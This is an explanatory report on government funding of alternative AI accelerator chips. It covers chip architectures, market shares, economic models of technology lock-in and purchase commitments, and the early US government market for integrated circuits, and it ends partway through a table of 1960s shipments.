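# Public investment in alternative AI chips and its influence on the direction of AI

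## What an AI accelerator is and how governments try to influence it

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do AI calculations much faster than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Advanced AI systems run on accelerators, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs) sold mainly by two American companies, Nvidia and AMD. Chip companies plan their products around their largest customers, which today are private firms with very large data centres. Several governments fund, buy or require accelerators that differ from the GPU, because they want a domestic supplier, lower energy use or machines suited to science. Some also hope to change which hardware the industry pursues, and so which AI methods and abilities advance first.

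Public-private competition here means rivalry between the chip designs that governments support and the roadmaps that private customers pay for. A roadmap is a company's plan for its next few generations of chips.

### Why AI needs special chips

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Most of the computation in both is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a table of weights by a list or table of inputs. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* estimates that training a leading model takes about 10<sup>25</sup> multiplications, each followed by an addition.

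A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens, and it might represent each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. One table of numbers in the model might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which is a realistic size. To process one token with this table, the chip multiplies each row by the list, item by item, and adds up the products for that row, which takes about 67 million multiplications and as many additions in total. No row depends on the result of another, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can work on many rows at once. A general-purpose processor has far fewer of these units because it devotes much of its area to running varied sequences of instructions quickly.

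The chip also has to move the weights to its arithmetic units, normally from separate memory. At two bytes each, the weights take up 134 million bytes. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. The H100 can perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on two-byte numbers and read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. In this example, it needs about 0.14 microseconds for the arithmetic and 40 microseconds to read the weights, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

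Processing many tokens together reduces the reading needed per token, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every token in the batch. At around 300 tokens the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and above that number it takes longer. Training puts thousands of tokens through the same weights at once, so arithmetic limits its speed. When a language model writes an answer, it produces tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it, so data movement limits its speed. Operators can use each read for more tokens by batching requests from many users. But, as Peake explains, the chip must also read separate stored data for each user's conversation, and in long conversations this reading becomes the bottleneck.

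### Types of accelerator

A chip's architecture is the basic way it arranges arithmetic, memory and the movement of data. Much of the difference between architectures is in how they get numbers to the arithmetic units.

Engineers first developed the GPU to draw images. A large Nvidia GPU contains about a hundred or more similar processors. Each keeps many streams of instructions in progress and switches to another when one is waiting for data. In 2017 Nvidia added units that multiply small blocks of a matrix in one step. GPUs with these units can still render graphics and run scientific simulations. That flexibility uses chip area and energy, but it also lets researchers try methods that the chip's designers did not foresee.

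Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) gives up part of this flexibility. Its core is a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number once and use it many times. Peake reports that the first TPU ran neural-network inference 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor, with 80 times better energy efficiency. Amazon's Trainium chips use the same kind of grid. Both are alternative accelerators, meaning accelerators whose architecture differs from the GPU's.

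In a dataflow chip, software lays out the steps of a model across the chip in advance. Each step starts when its inputs arrive and sends its result directly to the next, which reduces the use of memory outside the chip. This design suits computations with a fixed pattern better than those that change as they run.

Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimetres across, into dozens of large chips or hundreds of small ones. A wafer-scale accelerator is a single chip that takes up most of the wafer. This leaves room for a lot of fast memory beside the arithmetic units, but the chip needs special power and cooling equipment and must be designed to work despite the defects that every wafer contains. The American company Cerebras sells wafer-scale accelerators.

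In-memory chips perform multiplication in the memory that stores the weights. In the analogue version, each memory cell holds a weight as an electrical conductance, and a voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the product of the two. The currents add up on a shared wire, so the addition needs no extra circuit. But noise limits the precision, and converting between analogue and digital signals uses energy.

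Optical chips encode numbers in light and multiply them by dimming or combining beams. Light can carry many signals at once, but storage and most of the steps between multiplications still need electronics, so converting between light and electrical signals adds major overhead.

Neuromorphic chips are modeled on the nervous system. Their artificial neurons exchange brief pulses and use little energy when no pulses arrive. The chips suit neural networks designed around such pulses, and these networks work differently from the ones in today's language models.

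Peake lists GPUs, TPU-style chips, the Cerebras wafer and an inference chip from Groq as the architectures in real deployment so far, with no analogue, optical or neuromorphic designs. This points to a difficulty for any government that wants to change the course of AI. An accelerator that resembles the GPU can run existing models with moderate effort, but gives researchers little reason to try different ones. A neuromorphic chip might make quite different methods attractive, but most existing AI programs would need extensive changes to run on it.

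### Number formats

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. More bits give greater precision but take longer to move and need larger circuits. The last column below applies the H100's memory speed to the table of weights in the earlier example.

| Format | Approximate precision | Typical use | Time to read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (64-bit) | 16 decimal digits | Physical simulation | 160 microseconds |
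| FP32 (32-bit) | 7 decimal digits | Graphics, earlier neural networks | 80 microseconds |
| 16-bit | 2 to 3 decimal digits | Training and inference | 40 microseconds |
| 8-bit | At most 256 values | Training and inference | 20 microseconds |
| 4-bit | At most 16 values | Mainly inference | 10 microseconds |

A simulation of weather or an explosion may run through millions of small steps, and rounding errors can build up. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better, especially when the software applies a shared scaling factor to each block of numbers. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Circuits for 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) also take up area that a designer could use for low-precision arithmetic. A public laboratory that runs simulations and a company that trains language models therefore have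 reasons to want different chips.

Epoch AI finds little or no room to shrink the common number formats below 4 bits. If that is right, further gains will have to come from manufacturing, memory and architecture, which strengthens the case for trying other designs. Change may still be slow. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to reach widespread adoption in past cycles, and a new architecture requires much more change from users than a new format does.

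### Software and design cost

Programmers use an accelerator through its software stack, the compilers, libraries and tools that turn a program into instructions for that chip. Nvidia's stack, CUDA, dates from 2006, and Nvidia has kept the same programming model while adding hardware features. A competitor has to write its own stack and then convince customers to move their programs to it and retest them. Around 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, still described the software for application-specific AI chips as underdeveloped. The difficulty of switching can produce lock-in, in which a design stays dominant whatever its merits. One remedy is co-design, in which hardware and software teams work together from the start and future users influence the chip's design.

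Design cost is the one-off cost of developing a chip and its software, which a company must meet before it sells the first unit. For the most advanced manufacturing processes, it is commonly hundreds of millions of dollars. If it is $500 million, it adds $500 to the cost of each chip when spread over a million chips, but $50,000 when spread over 10,000. That is more than the H100's release price, which Epoch AI gives as $34,000. A government that bought 10,000 chips at that price would pay $340 million, too little to cover the design, let alone the manufacturing. An order of that size can help a new architecture, but the company will also need other customers or a separate contribution to the design cost.

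### The scale of private demand

Few public programmes come close to spending as much as those other customers. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to company statements collected by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The total of about $740 billion overstates the market for accelerators because it includes buildings and other infrastructure as well as chips.

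Public spending on computing has been far smaller. Around 2023, the AI Now Institute described national investments in the hundreds of millions of dollars and a British plan to spend £100 million on computing capacity. At their 2026 rate, the four companies spend £100 million in less than two hours. The gap would matter less for chip design, where a few hundred million dollars could cover much of the cost of one design.

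Demand is also growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace continued through a five-year public programme, the computing power sold each quarter would be about a hundred times greater at the end than at the start. An order that seemed large when officials planned it could therefore be a small share of the market by the time the chips are delivered.

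Suppliers are usually compared in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Voronoi's *Ranked* uses this measure for shipments in the last quarter of 2025. The shares below are calculated from its figures and cover only these five designers.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
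| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Other estimates of Nvidia's share vary widely. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gave it about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026, while a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), gave it about 90% of the accelerator market in August. The higher figure probably leaves out chips that cloud companies design mainly for their own data centres. Excluding Google and Amazon raises Nvidia's share in the table to 89%.

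Google's position has strengthened since then. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure in the table. An alternative accelerator can win a large share of the market, at least when the company behind it is also a huge customer.

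These numbers are rough, since most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. They also measure peak arithmetic speed, but the speed of moving data often limits inference. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference performance can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests. The table may therefore understate the inference performance of chips whose main advantage is fast memory.

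Ownership of AI computing capacity is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies are hyperscalers, which run data centres on the largest scale. Whether industry adopts a new accelerator depends heavily on their decisions, and Google and Amazon already have their own designs to favour.

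### Public instruments and the three steps

For public money to change the direction of AI, all of the following must happen:

1. Public money brings to market a design that would otherwise have arrived later or not at all.
2. Industry adopts the design, beyond the agencies and laboratories that the government itself pays.
3. The new hardware changes which AI capabilities advance.

Governments can try to influence AI accelerators through push funding, which pays for research in advance, and pull funding, which pays for a product that meets a standard.

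| Instrument | How it works | Where it acts most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | The government pays researchers to explore a design, with no product guaranteed. | Bringing a design to market |
| Co-development contract | The government shares a company's design cost and gains a say in the specification. | Bringing a design to market |
| Purchase | A public body buys finished chips or computers for its own use. | Early sales |
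| Advance market commitment | The government makes a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, if it meets stated requirements. | Bringing a design to market and early sales |
| Equity stake | The government buys shares in a chip company, which gains capital for development or production. | Bringing a design to market |
| Shared test facility | The government installs new chips where researchers and companies can try them. | Adoption |
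| Order to buy domestic products | The government requires certain buyers to choose chips from suppliers at home. | Adoption |

The instruments differ in who bears the loss if a chip fails. With a research grant, the public loses its money if the design does not work. With an advance market commitment, the company bears that loss, so it must be able to finance development and must trust the government to keep its promise. A requirement to buy domestic products can create sales even for an inferior chip, so those sales are weak evidence of whether anyone would choose it freely.

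To influence AI, a programme must bring its chip design to market, the chip must be adopted, and its adoption must change which capabilities advance. The chance that all three steps succeed is lower than the chance of any single step. For example, if each step had an even chance once the previous one had succeeded, the combined chance would be one in eight. Even a commercially successful chip is therefore not enough to establish influence over AI.

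No instrument in the table acts directly on capabilities. A test facility comes closest, because researchers there can try methods that run poorly on GPUs. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software. An alternative accelerator that only runs today's models at lower cost may speed up AI as a whole without changing its direction. However, uneven savings could still favour some abilities over others. For example, faster memory helps models write out long chains of reasoning more than it helps training, where arithmetic is usually the limit.

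## Economic models of why an industry settles on one design

Companies and their customers decide whether a publicly funded chip reaches the market and whether industry adopts it. Economists have built simple models of such decisions, mostly for other technologies. The models below cover how buyers settle on one design, where researchers direct their effort, when a specialised chip earns back its design cost, and how a promise to buy can lead a company to invest.

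### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Many technologies become more attractive as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. When programmers write more software for a chip, the next buyer can do more with it, and when a company sells more chips, it can spend more on the next version. W. Brian Arthur modelled the consequences in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The model is best known from a later paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which has the same basic mechanism.

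Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose at once and keep the choice. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, naturally prefer B.

| Buyer | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a<sub>R</sub> + r × n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>R</sub> + r × n<sub>B</sub> |
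| S | a<sub>S</sub> + s × n<sub>A</sub> | b<sub>S</sub> + s × n<sub>B</sub> |

Here n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> are the numbers sold so far. The letters a and b stand for what each technology is worth to a buyer before anyone else has it, and r and s for the value that each past sale adds. An S buyer gives up B and chooses A when

n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub> > (b<sub>S</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>) / s.

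The left side is A's lead in sales. The right side is the S buyer's natural preference for B divided by the value of one more sale. Once A's lead passes this threshold, both types buy A, so every sale adds to the lead and the S buyers never return to B. B can win in the same way. Until either technology crosses its threshold, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall with each sale. Arthur proves that one technology eventually takes the whole market, though it need not be the one that would have served buyers better in the long run.

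Suppose S buyers value B 2 units above A, R buyers value A 2 units above B, and each past sale adds 0.1 to a design's value. The threshold is then a lead of 20 sales (2 ÷ 0.1), beyond which both groups buy the leading design. From an equal start, each design has an even chance of winning, and the market settles after somewhat more than 400 sales on average. If A gets 10 sales ahead, its chance of winning rises to about three in four.

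Now suppose that A leads by 500 when a government decides to support B. An S buyer values A 48 units more than B, because the lead adds 50 and the buyer's natural preference for B takes away 2. A subsidy of 40 units on each B chip would not change anyone's choice. The government could instead buy B chips itself, and it would need more than 480 of them to bring the lead below 20 and win back the S buyers. Even with its lead cut to 19, A would still win more than nine times in ten. The government would have to buy 500 chips to give B an even chance, and more than 520 to make B every buyer's choice.

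These figures assume that private buyers stop buying while the government makes its purchases. If they keep buying 100 units of A a month, each month of delay adds 100 to the number the government must buy, and a programme that buys fewer than 100 a month never catches up.

A much smaller programme could have succeeded at the start. If the government makes one in ten of all purchases and always chooses B, while private buyers split evenly, B gets 55% of early sales. By the gambler's ruin formula, B then has about a 98% chance of taking the market. Once A's lead has passed 20, A gets 90% of sales despite the same public share, and its lead keeps growing. This is why Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to "tilt" the process at the outset. He also warns that subsidies are a poor way to keep the two technologies in balance, since a small subsidy does not revive the loser and a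 large one drives out the winner.

Arthur's model leaves out several features of real markets. Its buyers cannot wait, do not try to guess what later buyers will choose, and choose between technologies that nobody owns or prices. According to the 1989 paper, expectations can make lock-in worse because buyers may choose the technology they expect to win. But both technologies can survive if the benefits of extra sales eventually level off. The model also has many small buyers, whereas a single hyperscaler can create a large market for a chip, as Google has done with the TPU.

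### Where researchers direct their effort

In Arthur's model, a technology improves automatically as it sells. In practice, people choose which designs to improve, and the theory of directed technical change models that choice. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) describes two main forces. The market-size effect draws inventors to technologies with many potential users, because a better version earns more in a larger market. The price effect draws them to technologies that make scarce and therefore expensive goods. The strength of each effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily users switch from one good to the other when relative prices change.

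*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2011) applied the theory to clean and dirty production. In each period of the model, researchers choose a sector, and those who succeed in improving a machine profit from it. The expected profit from clean research relative to dirty research is the product of four clean-to-dirty ratios: the chance of success, the price of output, the number of workers who use the machines, and existing productivity. The last ratio matters because researchers build on earlier work.

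When clean and dirty output are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, market size and existing productivity affect the direction of research more than price does. Research then goes to the sector that is already ahead, which increases its lead. A large enough subsidy for clean research redirects research to the clean sector, so clean technology improves while dirty technology stands still. Eventually clean research becomes more profitable even without the subsidy, so the government can stop paying and research will stay in the clean sector.

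The further clean technology lags behind dirty technology, the larger the subsidy needed to redirect research toward it. Suppose the elasticity is 4, machines account for a third of production costs, and research is equally likely to succeed in either sector. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns about a quarter as much, so the subsidy must roughly quadruple its profit. If clean technology is a third as productive, the subsidy must raise the profit about ninefold. If research improves a technology by 20% a year, clean technology takes about four years to catch up in the first case and six in the second. Each year of delay adds about a year to the time needed.

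Accelerators are probably close substitutes when they can run the same model and the customer cares only about cost, as in much inference. Temporary support is most likely to work in such cases. A chip with strong 64-bit arithmetic is a poor substitute for one that trains language models, so public orders for it could sustain research on scientific chips without changing research on AI chips. The older technology may not decline even when research shifts away from it. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when the elasticity of substitution is low (between 1 and 1.5 in the example), dirty production keeps growing even after all researchers have moved to the clean sector.

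Evidence from energy and labour suggests that research responds to incentives in this way. Acemoglu and colleagues cite David Popp's finding that energy prices affected the number of American patents for energy-saving inventions between 1970 and 1994. Hémous and Olsen reviewed the wider literature in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* and judged it "increasingly evident" that economic incentives affect technology's direction. But a public chip order is a much smaller signal than the price changes in these studies, which affected whole economies.

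In the climate model, intervention is also justified because dirty production harms people who have no say in it. The theory explains how a subsidy could redirect chip research, but a government still needs to justify one with a comparable public benefit, such as lower electricity use or better scientific computing.

### When a specialised chip repays its design cost

Design cost is itself a source of increasing returns, because each extra sale spreads it more thinly. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, calculated how many specialised chips a company must make before they are a better purchase than general-purpose processors. The specialised chip is faster at first but costs more. For the same money, a buyer could purchase a series of general-purpose chips over several years, each better than the last. The specialised chip is worth buying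 if its speed exceeds the average speed of that series:

P<sub>s</sub> / P<sub>u</sub> ≥ (e<sup>rT</sup> − 1) / (rT).

P<sub>s</sub> is the speed of the specialised chip, and P<sub>u</sub> is the current speed of the general-purpose chip. T is the number of years of general-purpose computing that the price of one specialised chip would buy, and r is the continuous rate at which general-purpose chips improve. Thompson and Spanuth assumed that design costs $30 million, that either kind of chip costs $50 to produce, that design adds another $50 to the cost of each general-purpose chip, and that general-purpose chips are replaced every four years.

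If general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, a specialised chip that is 10 times as fast becomes worthwhile at a production volume of 167,000. At that volume, each chip's share of the design cost is $180, which brings its full cost to $230. The same money would buy 2.3 general-purpose chips, or about nine years of computing. Their average speed over those nine years would be about 10 times the starting speed, which makes the two options equally good.

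| Initial speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% yearly improvement | Chips needed at 8% yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Thompson and Spanuth use the 8% rate for 2008 to 2013. The comparison suggests that specialised chips struggled for decades because general-purpose processors kept catching up, and became attractive when that progress slowed. A rival to the GPU now has to compete with GPUs that keep improving.

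The thresholds in the right-hand column look too low, at least for small speed advantages. At 27,000 units, a chip costs as much as 46 years of general-purpose computing, which is far longer than buyers keep a chip. If buyers replaced both kinds of chip every four years, one that was twice as fast could cost at most twice as much. The company would then need to sell 200,000 chips, compared with 81,000 in the table.

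Costs have changed as well. In a later version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of a specialised chip at about $80 million with leading-edge manufacturing in 2018, and a design can now cost several hundred million. But the threshold depends on the ratio of the design cost to the cost of making each chip, and an accelerator costs far more to make than the $50 in the original calculation. A chip that cost $500 million to design and $5,000 to make would have a ratio of 100,000, compared with 600,000 originally, so every threshold would fall to a sixth of its earlier value. A chip twice as fast as a rival that improves by 48% a year would then need about 166,000 sales.

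Rewriting software raises the threshold further. At the $11 a line that Thompson and Spanuth assume, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, and one of 45 million lines about $500 million. Adding $500 million to the design cost in the accelerator example would double the threshold. The same expense discourages customers from switching back, which gives some protection to a new architecture that wins them over.

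Thompson and Spanuth expect some users to remain on general-purpose chips because specialisation gains them little, their market is too small, or they cannot coordinate their demand. A public programme could help with coordination by pooling orders. Twenty laboratories that each want 2,000 chips are too small to interest a designer separately, but together they would buy 40,000. Pooling would not help users who gain little from specialised chips.

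### Promises to buy a chip that does not yet exist

A company that develops a chip mainly for one buyer also faces what economists call a hold-up problem. Once the company has spent the design money and the chip is ready, the buyer can offer a price barely above production cost, and the company would still do better to accept than to sell nothing. A company that foresees this may never start developing the chip.

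A supplier may hesitate to invest if it can negotiate the terms of sale only afterwards. An advance market commitment is meant to solve this problem by fixing the terms while the supplier can still decide whether to invest. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) contains the first formal analysis, which models a donor negotiating with a vaccine supplier that has already invested. In the arrangement the paper describes, donors set up a fund that pays a specified subsidy on each dose that low-income countries buy, until the money runs out. Donors tried this with a $1.5 billion fund for a pneumococcal vaccine, and Britain has since taken up the idea for AI chips.

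Suppose a chip costs £300 million to design and £10,000 a unit to make, and sells for £20,000. The margin is £10,000 a chip, so the company needs 30,000 sales to recover the design cost. A government order worth £150 million buys 7,500 chips, a quarter of the sales needed, and contributes £75 million towards the design cost. Without a binding price, the government could wait until the chip was finished and offer £11,000 a unit, and the same 7,500 chips would contribute only £7.5 million.

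The company must find the other 22,500 sales elsewhere, and it will probably want more than that. If it spends the design money four years before the revenue arrives and its investors require 10% a year, it has to recover £439 million, which takes about 44,000 sales. If it also has only an even chance of producing a chip that works, it needs to expect about 88,000 sales if the chip succeeds. The government's 7,500 would then be less than a tenth of the sales needed to justify the project.

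A government could cover the whole £300 million by ordering 30,000 chips for £600 million. Alternatively, it could buy 7,500 chips at £50,000 each, for a total of £375 million. The second option is cheaper because the government does not pay to manufacture chips it may not need, but it leaves the company with less evidence that other customers want the product.

The promise has to be credible because the company spends money before the government pays. A new minister might cancel the programme, or officials might interpret the requirements more strictly once the chip exists. A company that puts the chance of payment at one half will value a £150 million order at about £75 million. A signed contract and money set aside in advance make the same order worth more to the company because they raise the chance of payment.

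The requirements also have to describe the right product. A vaccine's target disease may change little during development, but AI workloads can change a lot in the years it takes to design a chip. If officials ask for twice the performance of today's GPU, and GPUs improve by 30% a year, new GPUs will meet that target in less than three years. A narrow specification might exclude a good design that officials did not foresee, while a loose one could commit the government to a chip with unusable software. Kremer and colleagues find that the best terms depend heavily on how far a product has progressed, so terms that suit a finished prototype could fail for an optical chip still in the laboratory.

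The vaccine fund paid only when a country bought doses, so the supplier needed willing users as well as a product that met the requirements. A chip fund could usefully tie payment to adoption in the same way, by subsidising chips that laboratories and companies choose to buy.

### Is harmful lock-in common?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early events can have lasting effects, but they doubt that markets often stay with a design when switching to a better one would be worth the cost. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three claims that other writers tend to treat as one. An early choice may last and do no harm, it may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time, or it may be a mistake that people could have recognised and corrected at a cost below the benefit. Only the third is a market failure that policy could remedy,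 and Liebowitz and Margolis find no convincing case of it.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a better technology usually has an owner who can profit from its success. In an example from Arthur, the first buyer gets 10 units of value from technology A and only 4 from technology B, although B is better once enough people use it. Buyers who know only their own immediate payoffs choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could pay early buyers to choose it and recover the money from later ones. If B will create more value in the end, its owner can afford to pay more than A's owner. By this argument, investors would already be funding any alternative AI accelerator that was clearly better than the GPU.

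They support this with the history of home video recorders, which Arthur had cited as a possible case of lock-in to an inferior product. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had almost no competition in the American market for two years. In 1977 RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was ahead in the United States. By 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. Technical reviewers had found no consistent difference in picture quality, and buyers preferred the longer recording time.

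The video case shows that a visible advantage can overcome a head start. It is less informative about a mature market, because Betamax's two years of early sales were small compared with the sales that followed, and Betamax may never have passed Arthur's threshold. Nvidia has had far longer than Sony did to build its lead, and the owner of a rival design would have to compensate customers for leaving CUDA.

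A better reply to Liebowitz and Margolis is that an owner cannot always collect the full benefits of a technology. If a new chip makes climate research more accurate, or if competitors learn from it that a design works, its maker receives little of that value and will invest too little. Rough estimates in Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) suggest that markets substantially misdirect innovation in industrial automation, health care and energy. The estimates do not cover chips, but they make it hard to assume that private investors will fund every design worth having. The case for public support is therefore weak when officials only believe a chip will sell, and stronger when they can name a benefit that its owner would not capture.

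### Can officials identify the better design?

Even if the market has settled on the wrong design, a government may not know which one is right. Arthur concedes that a technology's eventual returns can be hard to ascertain, and mentions the dispute over solar subsidies as an example. Some writers argue that electric cars might have beaten petrol cars if companies had developed them throughout the twentieth century. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that nobody can test this, because nobody knows what batteries would be like after a century of research that did not happen. Likewise, nobody knows how good an analogue chip would be after 20 years of Nvidia-scale investment.

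Officials can respond by paying for information. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a model by Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals something about how good it is. A private buyer considers only its own result, although everyone learns from the trial. A planner who counts the benefit to everyone will experiment more and may avoid settling too early on the inferior technology. Arthur similarly suggests that the state could underwrite the exploration of promising but less popular paths, but notes that exploring many of them is expensive.

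This is a good answer for research grants and test facilities, but less so for large purchases. If the government in the earlier example divided its £150 million among five designs, each would sell 1,500 chips, or 5% of the number needed to recover its design cost. Spreading the money produces more information but makes it less likely that any chip becomes a viable product. A government could reduce this conflict by funding several prototypes cheaply and placing one large order after testing them, but by then the incumbent's lead would have grown.

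### Missing measurements

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse these results. In the example from Arthur's model, a lead of 500 was decisive because each sale added 0.1 to a design's value. If each sale added 0.001, the threshold would be 2,000, and the same lead would not affect anyone's choice. Nobody can tell from Nvidia's market share alone which case is closer to the truth, because a high share could reflect either lock-in or a product that most customers would choose anyway.

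| Question | Measurement needed |
|---|---|
| Has lock-in occurred? | How much an additional user or program adds to a chip's value, and whether that benefit levels off |
| Can temporary support redirect research? | How readily customers switch between accelerators when relative prices change |
| Will a new chip repay its design cost? | Its speed on the programs customers use, the cost of moving their software, and the GPU's rate of improvement |
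| Is a promise to buy large enough? | The design cost, the margin, the chance of technical success and likely private sales |

Companies know some of these figures but have reasons to keep them private, and they are uncertain about the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues note that researchers had not systematically estimated the elasticity that determines, in their model, whether temporary support is enough.

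A programme could collect part of the evidence itself, for example by offering laboratories different discounts on the same alternative accelerator and recording how many switch, what they spend on software, and whether they buy again at full price. Whether they buy again would be especially informative, because a laboratory that has already moved its software and still returns to GPUs probably has a reason other than the cost of switching.

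## Government-backed markets in integrated circuits, nuclear reactors and machine tools

Economic models describe how an early public order can decide which of several competing designs wins, but they don't explain how a government comes to back a particular one. In the three cases below, the US government paid for a technology before it had a commercial market, and civilian buyers later adopted a version of it. In each case, it matters who chose the design, what the government paid for, what civilians bought, and what would probably have happened without government funding.

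### Integrated circuits

Early electronic equipment contained thousands of separate parts joined by wires and solder, and any part or joint could fail. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) cites a 1952 study which found that trouble with vacuum tubes kept 60% of the US Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors were more reliable than tubes, but engineers used them to build more complex equipment, so the number of joints kept growing. An integrated circuit removes most of the joints because manufacturers form all its parts in one piece of semiconductor.

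The armed forces had already funded several other ways to make circuits smaller or more reliable.

| Programme | Funder and period | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkertoy | Navy, 1950–53 | Machines assembled separate parts into a stack with a vacuum tube on top |
| Micro-Module | Army, 1957–63 | Similar stacks, with transistors in place of tubes |
| Thin-film circuits | Army, 1957–59; Navy, from 1958 | Films on an inactive base formed the simpler parts, and manufacturers added transistors separately |
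| Molecular electronics | Air Force, from 1959 | A single block of material did the work of a whole circuit, with no match between its regions and ordinary parts |

The Army spent $26 million on Micro-Module, mainly at the electronics company RCA. The modules were more reliable than other transistor circuits, but they still contained separate parts and joints. Tinkertoy had met its technical goals, but by the time it ended, new methods of producing transistors had made it obsolete. Both programmes improved the assembly of separate parts, a step that the integrated circuit largely removed.

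The Air Force thought that neither Micro-Module nor thin films would improve reliability enough. It wanted devices at least ten times as reliable as existing components, and in April 1959 it hired Westinghouse to develop molecular electronics. A Defense Department advisory group had objected that the plan was based on abstract requirements instead of scientific fact, but officials overruled it. Westinghouse demonstrated a phonograph with a molecular amplifier within a year. But engineers found it harder to use what they already knew about circuits, because a molecular device was a block without recognisable parts.

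Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments kept the familiar circuit parts but made them all from semiconductor material. He demonstrated a working circuit in August 1958, about seven months before the Westinghouse contract began. The company paid for the work, but it knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor realised that a process his company had developed for transistors could produce such circuits in quantity.

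The Air Force then gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop silicon circuits, while continuing to fund Westinghouse. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an official history from about 1965, presents the integrated circuit as the first useful result of molecular electronics and gives much of the credit to Air Force and Defense Department management. But Slomovic quotes a 1977 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study which found that "substantially none" of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defence-sponsored projects. The order of events supports the MIT finding as it applies to the invention of the integrated circuit. The Air Force has a better claim to credit for recognising a design from outside its main programme and helping turn it into a product.

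### The Minuteman and Apollo orders

Two government projects gave integrated circuits a market. The Air Force wanted its Minuteman II nuclear missile to fly further without carrying less or becoming less reliable. Lighter electronics could achieve this without a new propulsion system. Autonetics, the contractor for the guidance system, considered thin films, Micro-Modules and integrated circuits. It proposed integrated circuits, and the Air Force accepted.

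Texas Instruments won a contract in 1962 to design custom circuits for the Minuteman missile. The Computer History Museum's *1962* gives the number of designs as 22, while the museum's catalogue gives 13. *Minuteman integrated circuits* (Platzek and Kilby, 1964) describes engineers from the contractor and the supplier working on the designs together, an early example of co-design.

NASA, the US space agency, announced in 1962 that the guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use integrated circuits. Each computer needed about 4,000, and the programme bought about 200,000 at $20 to $30 each, according to the museum. The total was therefore $4 million to $6 million. The Minuteman II missile programme soon overtook Apollo in purchases of integrated circuits. BusinessWeek's *A tiny chip brings a big payoff* (1965) reported that a division of North American Aviation, the parent company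 of Autonetics, had ordered $16 million worth of circuits. That equalled a fifth of American shipments that year.

The economist John Tilton compiled the yearly market figures that Slomovic reprints. Tilton estimated the government's purchases for 1962 to 1964. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Year | Government share | Total shipments | Government purchases | Other purchases |
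|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | $4 million | $4 million | $0 |
| 1963 | 94% | $16 million | $15 million | $1 million |
| 1964 | 85% | $41 million | $35 million | $6 million |
| 1965 | 72% | $79 million | $57 million | $22 million |
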